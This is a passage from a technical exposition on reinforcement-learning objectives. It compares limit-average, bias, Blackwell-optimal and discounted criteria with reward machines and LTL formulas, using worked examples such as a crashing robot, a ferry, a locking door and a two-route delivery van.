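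*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives the same identity in matrix form. It multiplies the vector of expected rewards in each state by a limiting matrix, whose entries are the long-run shares of time spent in each state from each starting state.

Two stationary policies with equal transition frequencies therefore have the same limit average under every reward function. Conversely, if the policies differ in the frequency of some transition, a reward of 1 for that transition and 0 for all others gives them different limit averages. For the robot, d(rest) is 1 and the other two frequencies are 0 under every policy.

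Subramani and colleagues explain their result by saying that limit averages can't distinguish policies whose trajectory distributions coincide after a finite amount of time. But limit averages depend only on long-run frequencies, so policies can also tie when their distributions never coincide. The ferry policy Settle tries to cross from the west bank at every step and stays east once it lands. Suppose another policy, Dawdle, does the same but tries to cross with probability only 1/100 at each step. Since half of all attempts fail, Settle takes 2 steps on average to land and Dawdle takes 200. At every time after the start, Dawdle is more likely than Settle to still be in the west, so their distributions never coincide. But the long-run share of time spent resting in the east is 1 for both, so they tie under every limit-average reward.

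The policies tie only because the robot passes the gate once. If it returned to the gate every 100 steps, crashes would have a frequency of c/100 and the limit average would be −10c.

### Early rewards and early choices

Early actions can still matter under a limit average. At the fork to gold, silver and bronze, the agent's first action determines its limit average.

A stationary policy's run always ends up in a set of states that it never leaves. The limit average is therefore the sum of the average rewards in these sets, each weighted by the probability of ending up there. Rewards earned before the run enters such a set don't affect the limit average, but earlier actions can, because they can change these probabilities.

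Now suppose that a crash sends the robot to a scrapyard, where it stays forever, while careful driving still leads to the dock. Give each step in the scrapyard a reward of −1 and each step at the dock 0. The limit average is then −c, where c is the probability of a crash, so it ranks all stationary policies in the same order as the formula "never crash", even without a penalty for the crash itself.

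This works as long as the state records the crash, so the scrapyard doesn't have to be unpleasant. We could instead split the dock into two states, "dock, undamaged" and "dock, damaged", in which the robot can do the same things. Whether a limit average can express "never crash" may therefore depend on a modelling decision that the designer made before thinking about rewards. A reward machine can keep the record outside the environment, as we explain in "Visiting a petrol station exactly once".

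Recording the crash lets the designer rank the policies correctly, but it changes the size of the penalty. If every step after the crash has a reward of −1, the crash is as bad as losing 1 per step forever. No such per-step penalty is equivalent to a single loss of 1,000, because any permanent loss, however small, eventually adds up to more than 1,000.

### Gain and bias

The total rewards of the robot's two policies differ by 1,000 after any number of steps N. The difference disappears in the limit average only because it is divided by N, which grows without bound. One repair is to keep the limit average as the main criterion and break ties by the difference in total reward. Operations researchers worked out the details from the 1960s onwards.

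The starting point is to look at discounted values as γ approaches 1. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one and found the method simpler than the earlier approach of Ronald Howard. For a stationary policy in a finite environment, the discounted value has the form

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + (a term that vanishes as γ → 1).

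The number g is the gain, which is another name for the limit average. The number h is the bias, which measures how much more the policy earns in total than if it had earned g at every step:

h = lim E[ (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … + (r_{N−1} − g) ] as N → ∞.

These sums may oscillate forever, in which case h is their long-run average. For example, if the rewards alternate between 2 and 0, the gain is 1, the sums alternate between 1 and 0, and the bias is ½.

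For the robot, both policies have a gain of 0. The careful policy has a bias of 0 and the reckless policy a bias of −1,000. If each step at the dock earned 5, the reckless policy would have a discounted value of

−1,000 + 5γ/(1 − γ) = 5/(1 − γ) − 1,005.

Its gain would be 5 and its bias −1,005, where the extra −5 comes from the first step not earning the usual reward of 5. The careful policy would have the same gain and a bias of −5, so their biases would still differ by 1,000.

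The ferry has a vanishing term as well. With a reward of 1 for each landing, Shuttle, which crosses at every step, has the discounted value 1/((1 − γ)(2 + γ)). Expanding this in powers of 1 − γ gives

⅓ · 1/(1 − γ) + 1/9 + (1 − γ)/27 + …

At γ = 0.9, these three terms are about 3.333, 0.111 and 0.004, which add up to the 3.45 calculated earlier. The table gives the corresponding numbers for the other policies, including Idle, which never leaves the west bank.

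| Policy | Gain | Bias | Coefficient of (1 − γ) | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | ⅓ | 1/9 | 1/27 | 3.45 |
| Settle | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.91 |
| Dawdle | 0 | 1 | −199 | 0.05 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain ties Settle with Idle, but the bias separates them, because Settle lands once and Idle never does.

A policy is gain-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state. It is bias-optimal if it also has the highest bias, from every state, among the gain-optimal policies. *Models of Optimal Behavior* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) presents bias optimality as a way to take initial reward into account without choosing a discount factor, though it recommends no single criterion. According to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026), bias optimality is equivalent to average-overtaking optimality, which compares the policies'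 total rewards up to step N, averaged over N. For the robot, that comparison gives a difference of 1,000 at every N.

The bias can be used to find the best path to a goal where the agent then stays. Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, points out that gain optimality can't do this, because rewards along the way don't affect the average. He tested an algorithm for learning bias-optimal policies on a queue in which the controller decides whom to admit, and found that it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimized only the gain.

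### Blackwell optimality

Settle and Dawdle still have the same bias, because each lands exactly once and the bias doesn't depend on when. The next coefficient separates them because it is minus the average number of steps before the successful attempt, which makes it −1 for Settle and −199 for Dawdle.

Arthur Veinott generalised this way of breaking ties. A policy π is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π′ and every start state,

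lim inf (V_π(γ) − V_π′(γ)) / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

With n = −1, the condition multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, which leaves only the gains, so it is equivalent to gain optimality. With n = 0 it is equivalent to bias optimality, and each increase of n by 1 adds another coefficient to the comparison. *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality* extends the theory from ordinary transition probabilities to a larger class of non-negative matrices. Its policy-improvement algorithm finds a policy that maximises discounted reward for all sufficiently small positive interest rates, that is, for all γ close enough to 1.

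A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some γ₀ below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor from γ₀ up to 1. Such a policy is n-discount optimal for every n, so it is also gain-optimal and bias-optimal.

*Models of Optimal Behavior* gives an example in which the best policy stops changing once γ is high enough. The agent chooses among three loops. The near loop gives a reward of 2 per step after two steps with no reward, the middle loop gives 10 after five, and the far loop gives 11 after six. At γ = 0.9 their discounted values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the middle loop is best. The far loop overtakes it when 11γ⁶ > 10γ⁵, which means γ > 10/11, or about 0.909. The far loop remains best for all higher γ below 1, so it is Blackwell optimal.

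Every finite environment has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. The discounted value of a stationary policy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is some γ below 1 above which the ranking of these policies no longer changes. A policy that is optimal just above that γ remains optimal for every larger γ below 1.

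Blackwell's definition guarantees that a Blackwell-optimal policy is among the best for large γ, but not that every policy that is best for some large γ is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that each finite environment has a Blackwell discount factor, above which every optimal policy for the discounted reward is Blackwell-optimal. In the example with the three loops, this factor is 10/11. They also derive an upper bound on the factor for any environment whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. A designer who knows the environment can therefore find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one ordinary discounted problem.

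*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends Blackwell optimality to controllers that take risk into account as well as expected reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to training models to reason, where the aim is to maximise accuracy and then, among equally accurate policies, to minimise length. If the only reward is 1 for completing a correct answer, the gain is 0, the bias is the probability of a correct answer, and the next coefficient penalises length, so a Blackwell-optimal policy never gives up accuracy for a shorter answer.

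### What is lost when gain comes first

Strict priority suits that task, but it can give strange results for the robot. Suppose careful driving leads to a dock with no reward and reckless driving leads to a dock with a reward of 0.001 per step. The reckless policy ranks first because it has the higher gain, and the biases are never compared. Yet the robot needs a million steps at the better dock to make up for the crash penalty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the better dock adds only about 1 to the discounted return, so the careful policy has a much higher return. The reckless policy becomes better only when γ exceeds about 0.999999.

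A single number also cannot represent a ranking by gain first and bias second. To see why, suppose both ways of driving lead to a junction, where the robot chooses between a dock that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives no reward. A stationary policy is now defined by its probability c of crashing and its probability q of choosing the dock with the reward. Its gain is q and its bias is −1,000c − 2q. For each q, the policies with gain q range from the worst, at c = 1, to the best, at c = 0.

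If a function J ranked every policy correctly by assigning it a real number, each q would have its own interval of numbers between J at c = 1 and J at c = 0. Intervals for different q couldn't overlap, because a policy with a higher q always ranks above one with a lower q. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more values of q between 0 and 1 than rational numbers, so no such J exists. Subramani and colleagues use lexicographic orderings, which break ties in this way, to show that some objectives can't be expressed by any function from policies to real numbers.

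The ordering also violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity. A policy that always crashes but chooses the paying dock with probability 0.000001 ranks above one that never crashes and always chooses the dock that pays nothing. If the probability is 0, the ranking reverses, and no probability in between makes the two policies equally good. To trade a crash against later income at a finite rate, a designer needs a discount factor or another number that sets the rate.

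A single number is enough if the designer only needs the best policy, because a discounted reward with γ above the Blackwell discount factor selects a Blackwell-optimal policy. But the designer has to know how high γ must be. Suppose the dock after the crash gives a reward of θ per step, while the dock after careful driving gives none. For positive θ, the reckless policy is better when γ exceeds 1,000/(1,000 + θ), which approaches 1 as θ shrinks. At θ = 0, the careful policy is best for every γ. The Blackwell discount factor therefore jumps from nearly 1 to 0 when θ reaches 0, and a designer who has only estimated θ can't rely on any fixed γ below 1.

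*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) studies what this means for an agent that has to learn the rewards and transition probabilities from experience. In its opening example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and close to 0. The first policy collects more reward early on, so it is better when θ is 0 or negative, while the second is better for any positive θ. The agent can't prove from noisy data that θ is exactly 0, however much data it collects. If it computes the best policy for its current estimates, it may keep switching between the two as its estimate of θ moves above and below 0.

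After t observations, Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats two actions as tied if they differ by less than t^(−1/4), and then compares them on the next criterion. Because this tolerance shrinks, the algorithm eventually detects any real difference. It shrinks more slowly than the errors in the estimates, so true ties still count as ties. They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero, whether the goal is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality. Their proof covers environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

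The agent may never know that it has found the right policy, though. It can stop after finitely many steps with any desired confidence only if the environment has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if no single action in any state offers a higher gain, and no action that ties on gain offers an improvement once bias is included. The uniqueness condition is the same for all the criteria, so looking only for the highest gain doesn't make it easier to know when to stop.

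Computing these policies is also harder than solving a discounted problem, even without any learning. Mahadevan notes that bias optimality requires at least two nested optimality equations, where the solutions of one restrict the choices in the next. For Blackwell optimality, Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method that solves up to three linear programs for each of |S| + 1 nested equations, where |S| is the number of states, and they know of no available implementation. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* proposes a two-stage approximation. The first stage maximises the gain and estimates the bias. The second solves another average-reward problem that uses minus the estimated bias as its reward and allows only the nearly best actions. According to the paper, the result should be close to bias-optimal if the estimates are accurate enough. Le and colleagues aim only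 for the highest limit average and reach it by solving a series of discounted problems with rising γ, as described in "Visiting a petrol station exactly once".

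## A door that locks behind the agent: what discounted rewards cannot rank

An agent starts in a room with one door, which leads to a corridor. At each step it can stay or leave, and the door locks behind it. The environment is deterministic and has three transitions:

- stay: (room, stay, room)
- leave: (room, leave, corridor)
- wait: (corridor, wait, corridor)

A stationary policy is a single number α, the probability of leaving at each step in the room. With α = 0, the agent never leaves. With α = 0.01, it takes 100 steps to leave on average, and the probability that it is still in the room after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. For any α above 0, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1.

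The formula □ stay therefore has the value 1 at α = 0 and 0 at every other α. A limit average has the same values if each step that begins in the room earns 1 and each step in the corridor earns 0. A policy with positive α earns this reward 1/α times on average, so its expected average reward over the first N steps tends to 0 as N grows. The formula and the limit average both rank never leaving first and tie all the other policies.

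With the same reward, the discounted value V satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − α)V, because the agent earns 1 now and is in the same position one step later with probability 1 − α. This gives

V(α) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)).

| α | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | Discounted value, γ = 0.999 | Limit average | Probability of never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 91.0 | 0 | 0 |
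| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A higher γ makes the value fall more steeply near α = 0. But for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, a policy with a lower α ranks higher, so no two policies tie.

### Why no other discounted reward works

Take any Markov reward, and let A be the discounted value of staying forever and L the value of leaving at once. A run that leaves at step T collects the first T rewards of an endless stay, worth (1 − γᵀ)A, and then γᵀL. Averaging over T gives

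V(α) = (1 − w)A + wL, where w = E[γᵀ] = α/(1 − γ(1 − α)).

The weight w rises steadily from 0 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1. Discounted Markov rewards can therefore produce only three orderings in this environment: lower α is better, higher α is better, or everything ties. They cannot rank never leaving first and leave all the rest tied.

A reward machine can produce more orderings, because its reward can depend on the past. For example, it can pay 1 for leaving on exactly the second step, which makes α = ½ the best stationary policy. But it can't produce the missing ordering either. Let M be the size of its largest reward. Until the agent leaves, the machine reads the same transitions as it would in an endless stay, so it pays the same rewards. From step T on, the rewards can differ by at most 2M per step, which adds up to at most 2Mγᵀ/(1 − γ). So

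|V(α) − V(0)| ≤ 2M/(1 − γ) · w.

The right-hand side approaches 0 as α does. If every policy with positive α had the same value v, then V(0) would be arbitrarily close to v, and therefore equal to v. The policy of never leaving would then have the same value as the others.

Subramani and colleagues state this limitation of Markov rewards and reward machines as Proposition 3.5. They explain it by continuity, since tiny changes to a policy cause only tiny changes in its value under a reward machine, whereas LTL and limit-average values can jump. More memory would not help, because the proof above uses only bounded rewards and a constant γ below 1.

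The discounted sum is continuous because two trajectories that agree for the first n steps have sums within 2Mγⁿ/(1 − γ) of each other, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows. The formula □ stay is not continuous, because it is true of a run that stays forever but false of any run that eventually leaves, however long it stays first.

Without the discount, a Markov reward can produce the jump. If leaving earns −1, everything else earns 0, and γ = 1, then the expected total reward is minus the probability of ever leaving. So the total is 0 for the policy that never leaves and −1 for every other policy.

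### What "never" costs

The jump lets a designer require that the agent never leave. With discounted rewards at γ = 0.9, a policy that leaves with probability 0.01 per step keeps 92% of the highest possible value, although it is certain to leave eventually. If leaving were irreversible and disastrous, that score would be misleading.

A policy with α equal to one in a billion stays for a billion steps on average, or nearly 32 years at one step per second, yet □ stay ranks it the same as walking out at once. If an agent cuts its risk of leaving at each step from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to one in a billion, its score under □ stay doesn't change. This makes learning difficult, as discussed in "A slow certain route against a quick gamble".

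Among stationary policies, the discounted reward in the table ranks one policy above another whenever the formula does. Both rank the same policy best, and the discounted reward also breaks the formula's ties among the others. Someone who cares only about the best policy, or who thinks less risk is better, can use the discounted reward here without any disadvantage.

The disagreement is more serious when policies can use memory. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin before the first step, leaves at once on heads and stays forever on tails. Its probability of never leaving is ½, so □ stay ranks it above every policy with a constant risk of leaving per step, including the one-in-a-billion policy. At γ = 0.9, however, the coin policy has a discounted value of 5.5 and the one-in-a-billion policy has almost 10. Changing the reward or γ cannot remove the conflict entirely. If never leaving has a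 higher discounted value than the coin policy, as the formula requires, then by continuity so does some policy with a small enough positive α, but the formula ranks the coin policy above that one.

Which ranking is more sensible depends on how long the agent will run. For the first 693 million steps, or about 22 years at one step per second, the agent is more likely to still be in the room under the one-in-a-billion policy than under the coin policy. After that, it is more likely to still be there under the coin policy. The formula □ stay ranks policies only by the probability that the agent stays forever, even if no real system will run that long.

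A designer who knows the relevant period can put it in the formula. "Stay for the first 1,000 steps" is an LTL formula, a conjunction of 1,000 parts, and policy α satisfies it with probability (1 − α)¹⁰⁰⁰. That is 0.999999 for the one-in-a-billion policy, 0.37 at α = 0.001 and 0.00004 at α = 0.01, so lower risk always ranks higher. However, the formula ignores everything after step 1,000. No limit-average reward can rank α = 0.01 above α = 0.1 in this environment, because under every policy with positive α the agent ends up spending all its time in the corridor.

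### Two kinds of continuity

A value that jumps at α = 0 does not violate the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The notation A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, A ~ B means that they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the axiom is that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1.

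The axiom is about the weight p in a mixture of two policies. Suppose A never leaves and C leaves at once. A single toss before the run selects A with probability p and C otherwise, so the mixture's value under □ stay is p, which varies continuously from 0 to 1. The coin policy is the case p = ½. Policy α is not a mixture of this kind, because it can leave at every step with the same positive probability, and so eventually leaves with probability 1.

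The formula's value is linear in the lottery, so the jump comes from the lottery itself. The endless stay has probability 1 when α = 0 and probability 0 for any positive α, so the two lotteries have no trajectory in common. The probabilities of finite beginnings still change gradually. For example, the agent stays for the first n steps with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as α approaches 0. Discounted values depend almost entirely on finite beginnings, so they change gradually too.

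Some constrained tasks do violate continuity. Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest policy whose crash probability is at most 1%, and ranks every policy that exceeds this limit below every policy that meets it. Let A be fast with a 1% crash probability, let B be slow with no crashes, and let C always crash. Then A is better than B, and B is better than C. Mixing any amount of C into A pushes the crash probability over the limit and makes the mixture worse than B, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a task of this type to show that constrained tasks can violate both continuity and independence.

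### Axioms about time

The four axioms don't restrict how value builds up over a run. For any utility u of finite histories, a designer can define the reward for a transition as the amount by which it changes u, so that the rewards add up to u. But this reward may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward can represent the preferences only if they also satisfy a condition about time.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there. It assumes that these preferences don't depend on earlier history and adds three axioms to the classical four. The agent must be indifferent between policies that differ only in actions it will never take. Taking an action must not change its preference between two plans for what to do next (dynamic consistency). As n grows, the utility of following policy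 Π for n steps and then switching to policy Ω must approach the utility of following Π forever (horizon continuity).

Dynamic consistency leads to rewards. For a given state s and action a, the agent has one utility function for plans before the action and another for the same plans after it. Both rank the plans in the same way. Utilities that represent the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so

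U(before) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(after)].

The constant R is the reward, and the factor Γ is the discount, which may depend on the state and action and sometimes exceed 1.

The probability of never leaving the room satisfies all of these axioms except horizon continuity. Staying for n steps and then leaving scores 0 for every n, while staying forever scores 1. The limit average also satisfies all but horizon continuity, because it equals this probability for every policy in the room, with or without memory. Pitis proves that all seven axioms hold for discounted values with a constant γ below 1 and for undiscounted sums in tasks that end, but his theorem doesn't cover limit averages.

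Horizon continuity also requires a discount on staying. Let U∞ be the utility of staying forever, Uₙ the utility of staying for n steps and then leaving, and Γ the factor for staying. Applying the equation n times gives U∞ − Uₙ = Γⁿ(U∞ − U₀). If U∞ and U₀ differ, the gap between U∞ and Uₙ can shrink to zero as n grows only if Γ is below 1. Pitis describes the axiom as a mild form of impatience that makes finite-term outcomes meaningful when the horizon is infinite. Under the axiom, keeping a rule for long enough and then breaking it is almost as good as keeping it forever. Someone who wants the rule never to be broken may reject that.

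Even together, the seven axioms do not imply a constant discount. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, and can climb down one level at a time but not up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, and staying on the middle path forever is worth 0. From the high path, heading straight down to the low path is worth 70, and doing so after one more step is worth 60. From the middle path, the same two choices are worth 80 and 70.

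With a constant γ, the reward must be 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path and 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path. The middle path then earns 10(1 − γ) more per step, so staying on it forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path, when it should be worth 50 less. A variable discount solves the problem. A step along the high path gets a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 25, and a step along the middle path gets a discount of 0.875 and no reward.

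A constant discount can still reproduce the value of the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis sets the reward for each action to the action's utility, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state. For □ stay, the reward is 1 − γ for staying and 0 for the other transitions. The construction works even though □ stay fails the seventh axiom, but it offers no guarantee for suboptimal policies and can reverse their order on the cliff.

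### From finite histories to endless runs

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over lotteries on finite histories. Its fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

The paper states this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) = 1, for instance, an even chance of t·A or B must be exactly as good as an even chance of t·B or A. The Markov reward follows if we take B to be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), a reward now plus a discounted remainder. The discount is constant only if γ(t) is the same for every transition.

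"Never leave" satisfies this axiom on finite histories. Let u be −1 if the agent has left and 0 otherwise. Then staying has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1, and leaving has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0, because nothing afterwards can change u.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* compares policies that run forever by their finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onward, its lottery over histories of length n is always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but only one choice among several. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* itself mentions Pitis's approach as an alternative.

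In the room, the utility of policy α after n steps is −(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ), so a lower α is strictly better for every n ≥ 1. Never leaving comes first, but the other policies no longer tie. The coin policy has a utility of −½ for every n ≥ 1, and every policy with a constant positive risk eventually falls below that. The rule therefore ranks the coin policy above a constant one-in-a-billion risk per step, as □ stay does. Under horizon continuity, however, a small enough constant risk must rank above the coin policy.

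No choice of utility lets this rule reproduce the ordering of □ stay exactly. For any utility u, the expected utility after n steps is a polynomial in α. Suppose every policy with positive α ties with leaving at once. Then, from some step N onward, each of these policies has the same expected utility as leaving at once, where N may depend on α. There are uncountably many values of α but only countably many values of N, so a single N works for infinitely many α. A polynomial that takes the same value at infinitely many points is constant, so from step N onward never leaving also has that value and ties with the rest. The rule for comparing endless runs therefore excludes the ordering without the fifth axiom.

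The same rule affects limit averages, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* counts among the objectives it covers. An appendix sets every discount factor to 1 and proves that a policy with a higher average reward eventually has a larger total. If the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias eventually has the larger total, provided the biases exist as ordinary limits. The rule therefore ranks policies more finely than the limit average does. With a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the room, the expected totals approach 100 for α = 0.01 and 10 for α = 0.1, so the rule ranks α = 0.01 above α = 0.1 even though their limit averages are equal.

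The rule can also leave two policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 1.5 once and then 1 at every step. The first has the larger total after every odd number of steps and the second after every even number, so neither stays ahead. Both have a limit average of 1, so they tie under that criterion.

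## Two choices that must differ: what a formula ranks and step-by-step rewards do not

A delivery van makes one round every morning and one every evening, taking route 1 or route 2 each time. The owner wants the van to take different routes in the morning and evening of each day, so that customers on both routes see it daily. The environment is deterministic, starts in the morning, and alternates between morning and evening whichever route the van takes. Its four transitions are m1 and m2 for routes 1 and 2 in the morning, and e1 and e2 for the same routes in the evening.

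Let V(i, j) be the value of always taking route i in the morning and route j in the evening. The task is to rank the policies (1,2) and (2,1) above (1,1) and (2,2). This ranking resembles "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two statements is true.

Under a discounted Markov reward R, the morning rewards arrive at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the evening rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. This gives

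V(i, j) = (R(mᵢ) + γR(eⱼ)) / (1 − γ²).

Under a limit average,

V(i, j) = (R(mᵢ) + R(eⱼ)) / 2.

In both cases the value is a sum of one term for the morning and one for the evening. Adding the values of the two different-route policies gives the same four terms as adding the values of the two same-route policies, so

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

If both policies on the left ranked above both policies on the right, the left side would be larger. So no discounted or limit-average Markov reward produces the ranking.

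A reward can still rank one of the acceptable policies first, but then it ranks the other last. If V(1,2) is higher than both V(1,1) and V(2,2), the equation makes V(2,1) lower than both. For example, a reward of 1 for m1 and 1 for e2 gives a limit average of 1 to (1,2), ½ to each same-route policy, and 0 to (2,1). Such a reward is enough for an owner who needs only one good policy. But a van that has already learned (2,1) must give up a working policy to maximize the reward, and if it changes one choice at a time, it will use a single route all day before it reaches (1,2).

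### One "next" operator, or one remembered choice

The formula

m1 ↔ ○ e2

ranks the four policies correctly. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if" and is short for an implication in each direction. The formula is true if the van takes route 1 on the first morning and route 2 that evening, or route 2 on the first morning and route 1 that evening. It checks only the first day, which is enough here because a deterministic stationary policy repeats the same day forever.

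Suppose a stationary policy takes route 1 with probability p in the morning and q in the evening. It satisfies the formula with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is ½ if the van's route is chosen by a coin toss before every round. This expression contains the product pq. Under a Markov reward, the policy's value in this environment is a constant plus a multiple of p plus a multiple of q, with no pq term.

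A reward machine needs to remember only the morning's route. It pays 1 in the evening if the van takes the other route and nothing otherwise. The discounted value of a stationary policy is then

γ/(1 − γ²) · [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q],

which orders all stationary policies exactly as the formula does. At γ = 0.9 the two acceptable policies are worth 4.74 and the same-route policies 0. The reward is still a number at each step, so the earlier failure came from the missing memory and not from the use of numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the general role of these machines in the same way: they keep enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into an ordinary Markov reward.

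The designer could also put the memory in the environment by splitting the evening into one state for each morning route. That would add stationary policies, because the van could choose its evening route based on the morning's. For example, it could toss a coin to choose its route each morning and take the other route each evening, which no stationary policy can do in the original environment.

### Sets of acceptable policies

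Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used the exclusive-or task to show the limits of discounted Markov rewards. Subramani and colleagues later adapted the proof to several other formalisms. Abel and colleagues considered three notions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, chosen from the deterministic stationary policies
- a partial ordering of those policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared
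- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can favour, for example, runs that reach a goal safely in under 30 steps or at least reach a subgoal in under 20

For each notion, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The exclusive-or task is their example for all three. For trajectories of two steps, the discounted return is R(mᵢ) + γR(eⱼ), and the same addition rules out the ranking. In another of their examples, the agent may move in any direction on a grid but must never change direction.

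A reward can express a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, the acceptable policies are exactly the optimal ones. In the loose sense, every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ in value. The van has four deterministic policies, so there are 15 non-empty sets of them, few enough to check them all.

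| Acceptable policies in the set | Number of sets | Reward, strict sense | Reward, loose sense | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The two sets that fail in both senses are "different routes" and "the same route". The sets of three fail only in the strict sense. Suppose every policy is acceptable except (2,2), which takes route 2 on both rounds. If the other three policies have equal values, as the strict sense requires, the equation gives (2,2) that value too. But the loose sense only requires (2,2) to rank last, and a reward of 1 for each use of route 1 achieves that. Abel and colleagues use this set to separate the two senses.

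The 2021 result is only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate it too strongly, as if every finite environment had such a set. An environment with one state has none, because each deterministic policy repeats one action, and a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set.

### Finding a reward when one exists

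Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The designer must know the environment, including γ. For each policy π, let ρ(s, a) be the discounted expected number of times that π takes action a in state s. The value of π is the sum of R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. Since ρ is known, each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can handle many of them efficiently.

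For a set of acceptable policies in the strict sense, the method compares these policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, because there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 4 actions and 20 states, that is more than a trillion. The linear program requires the acceptable policies to have equal values and every fringe policy to be worse by at least ε, and it maximizes ε. If ε can be positive, the method returns the reward, and otherwise no reward works.

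The fringe is enough because of a standard fact about discounted rewards. If a deterministic policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state and better from at least one. Repeating such changes leads to an optimal policy. A sequence of these changes can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy at least as good as an acceptable one. A sequence that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe to reach the optimum, so that unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy. Abel and colleagues count at most |A| fringe policies for each acceptable one, but a policy has |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours, and the method still runs in polynomial time with this larger number.

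For the van, the fringe of {(1,2), (2,1)} is {(1,1), (2,2)}. The linear program requires V(1,2) = V(2,1), V(1,1) + ε ≤ V(1,2) and V(2,2) + ε ≤ V(1,2). Adding the two inequalities and using the equation for the four values gives ε ≤ 0, so the method reports that no reward exists.

The path argument also applies to environments where the van's routes affect what happens next. The policies (1,2) and (2,1) differ in both states, so any path between them passes through (1,1) or (2,2). Abel and colleagues state that the exclusive-or task stays inexpressible even if the designer can choose the transition probabilities or γ along with the reward.

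The method extends to partial orderings, with one constraint for each policy comparison, so its running time is polynomial in the length of the list of comparisons, though a complete ordering of the policies can be exponentially long. The polynomial bound also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. If they may take only finitely many values, deciding whether any reward function fits a list of comparisons is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method is known and most computer scientists expect none.

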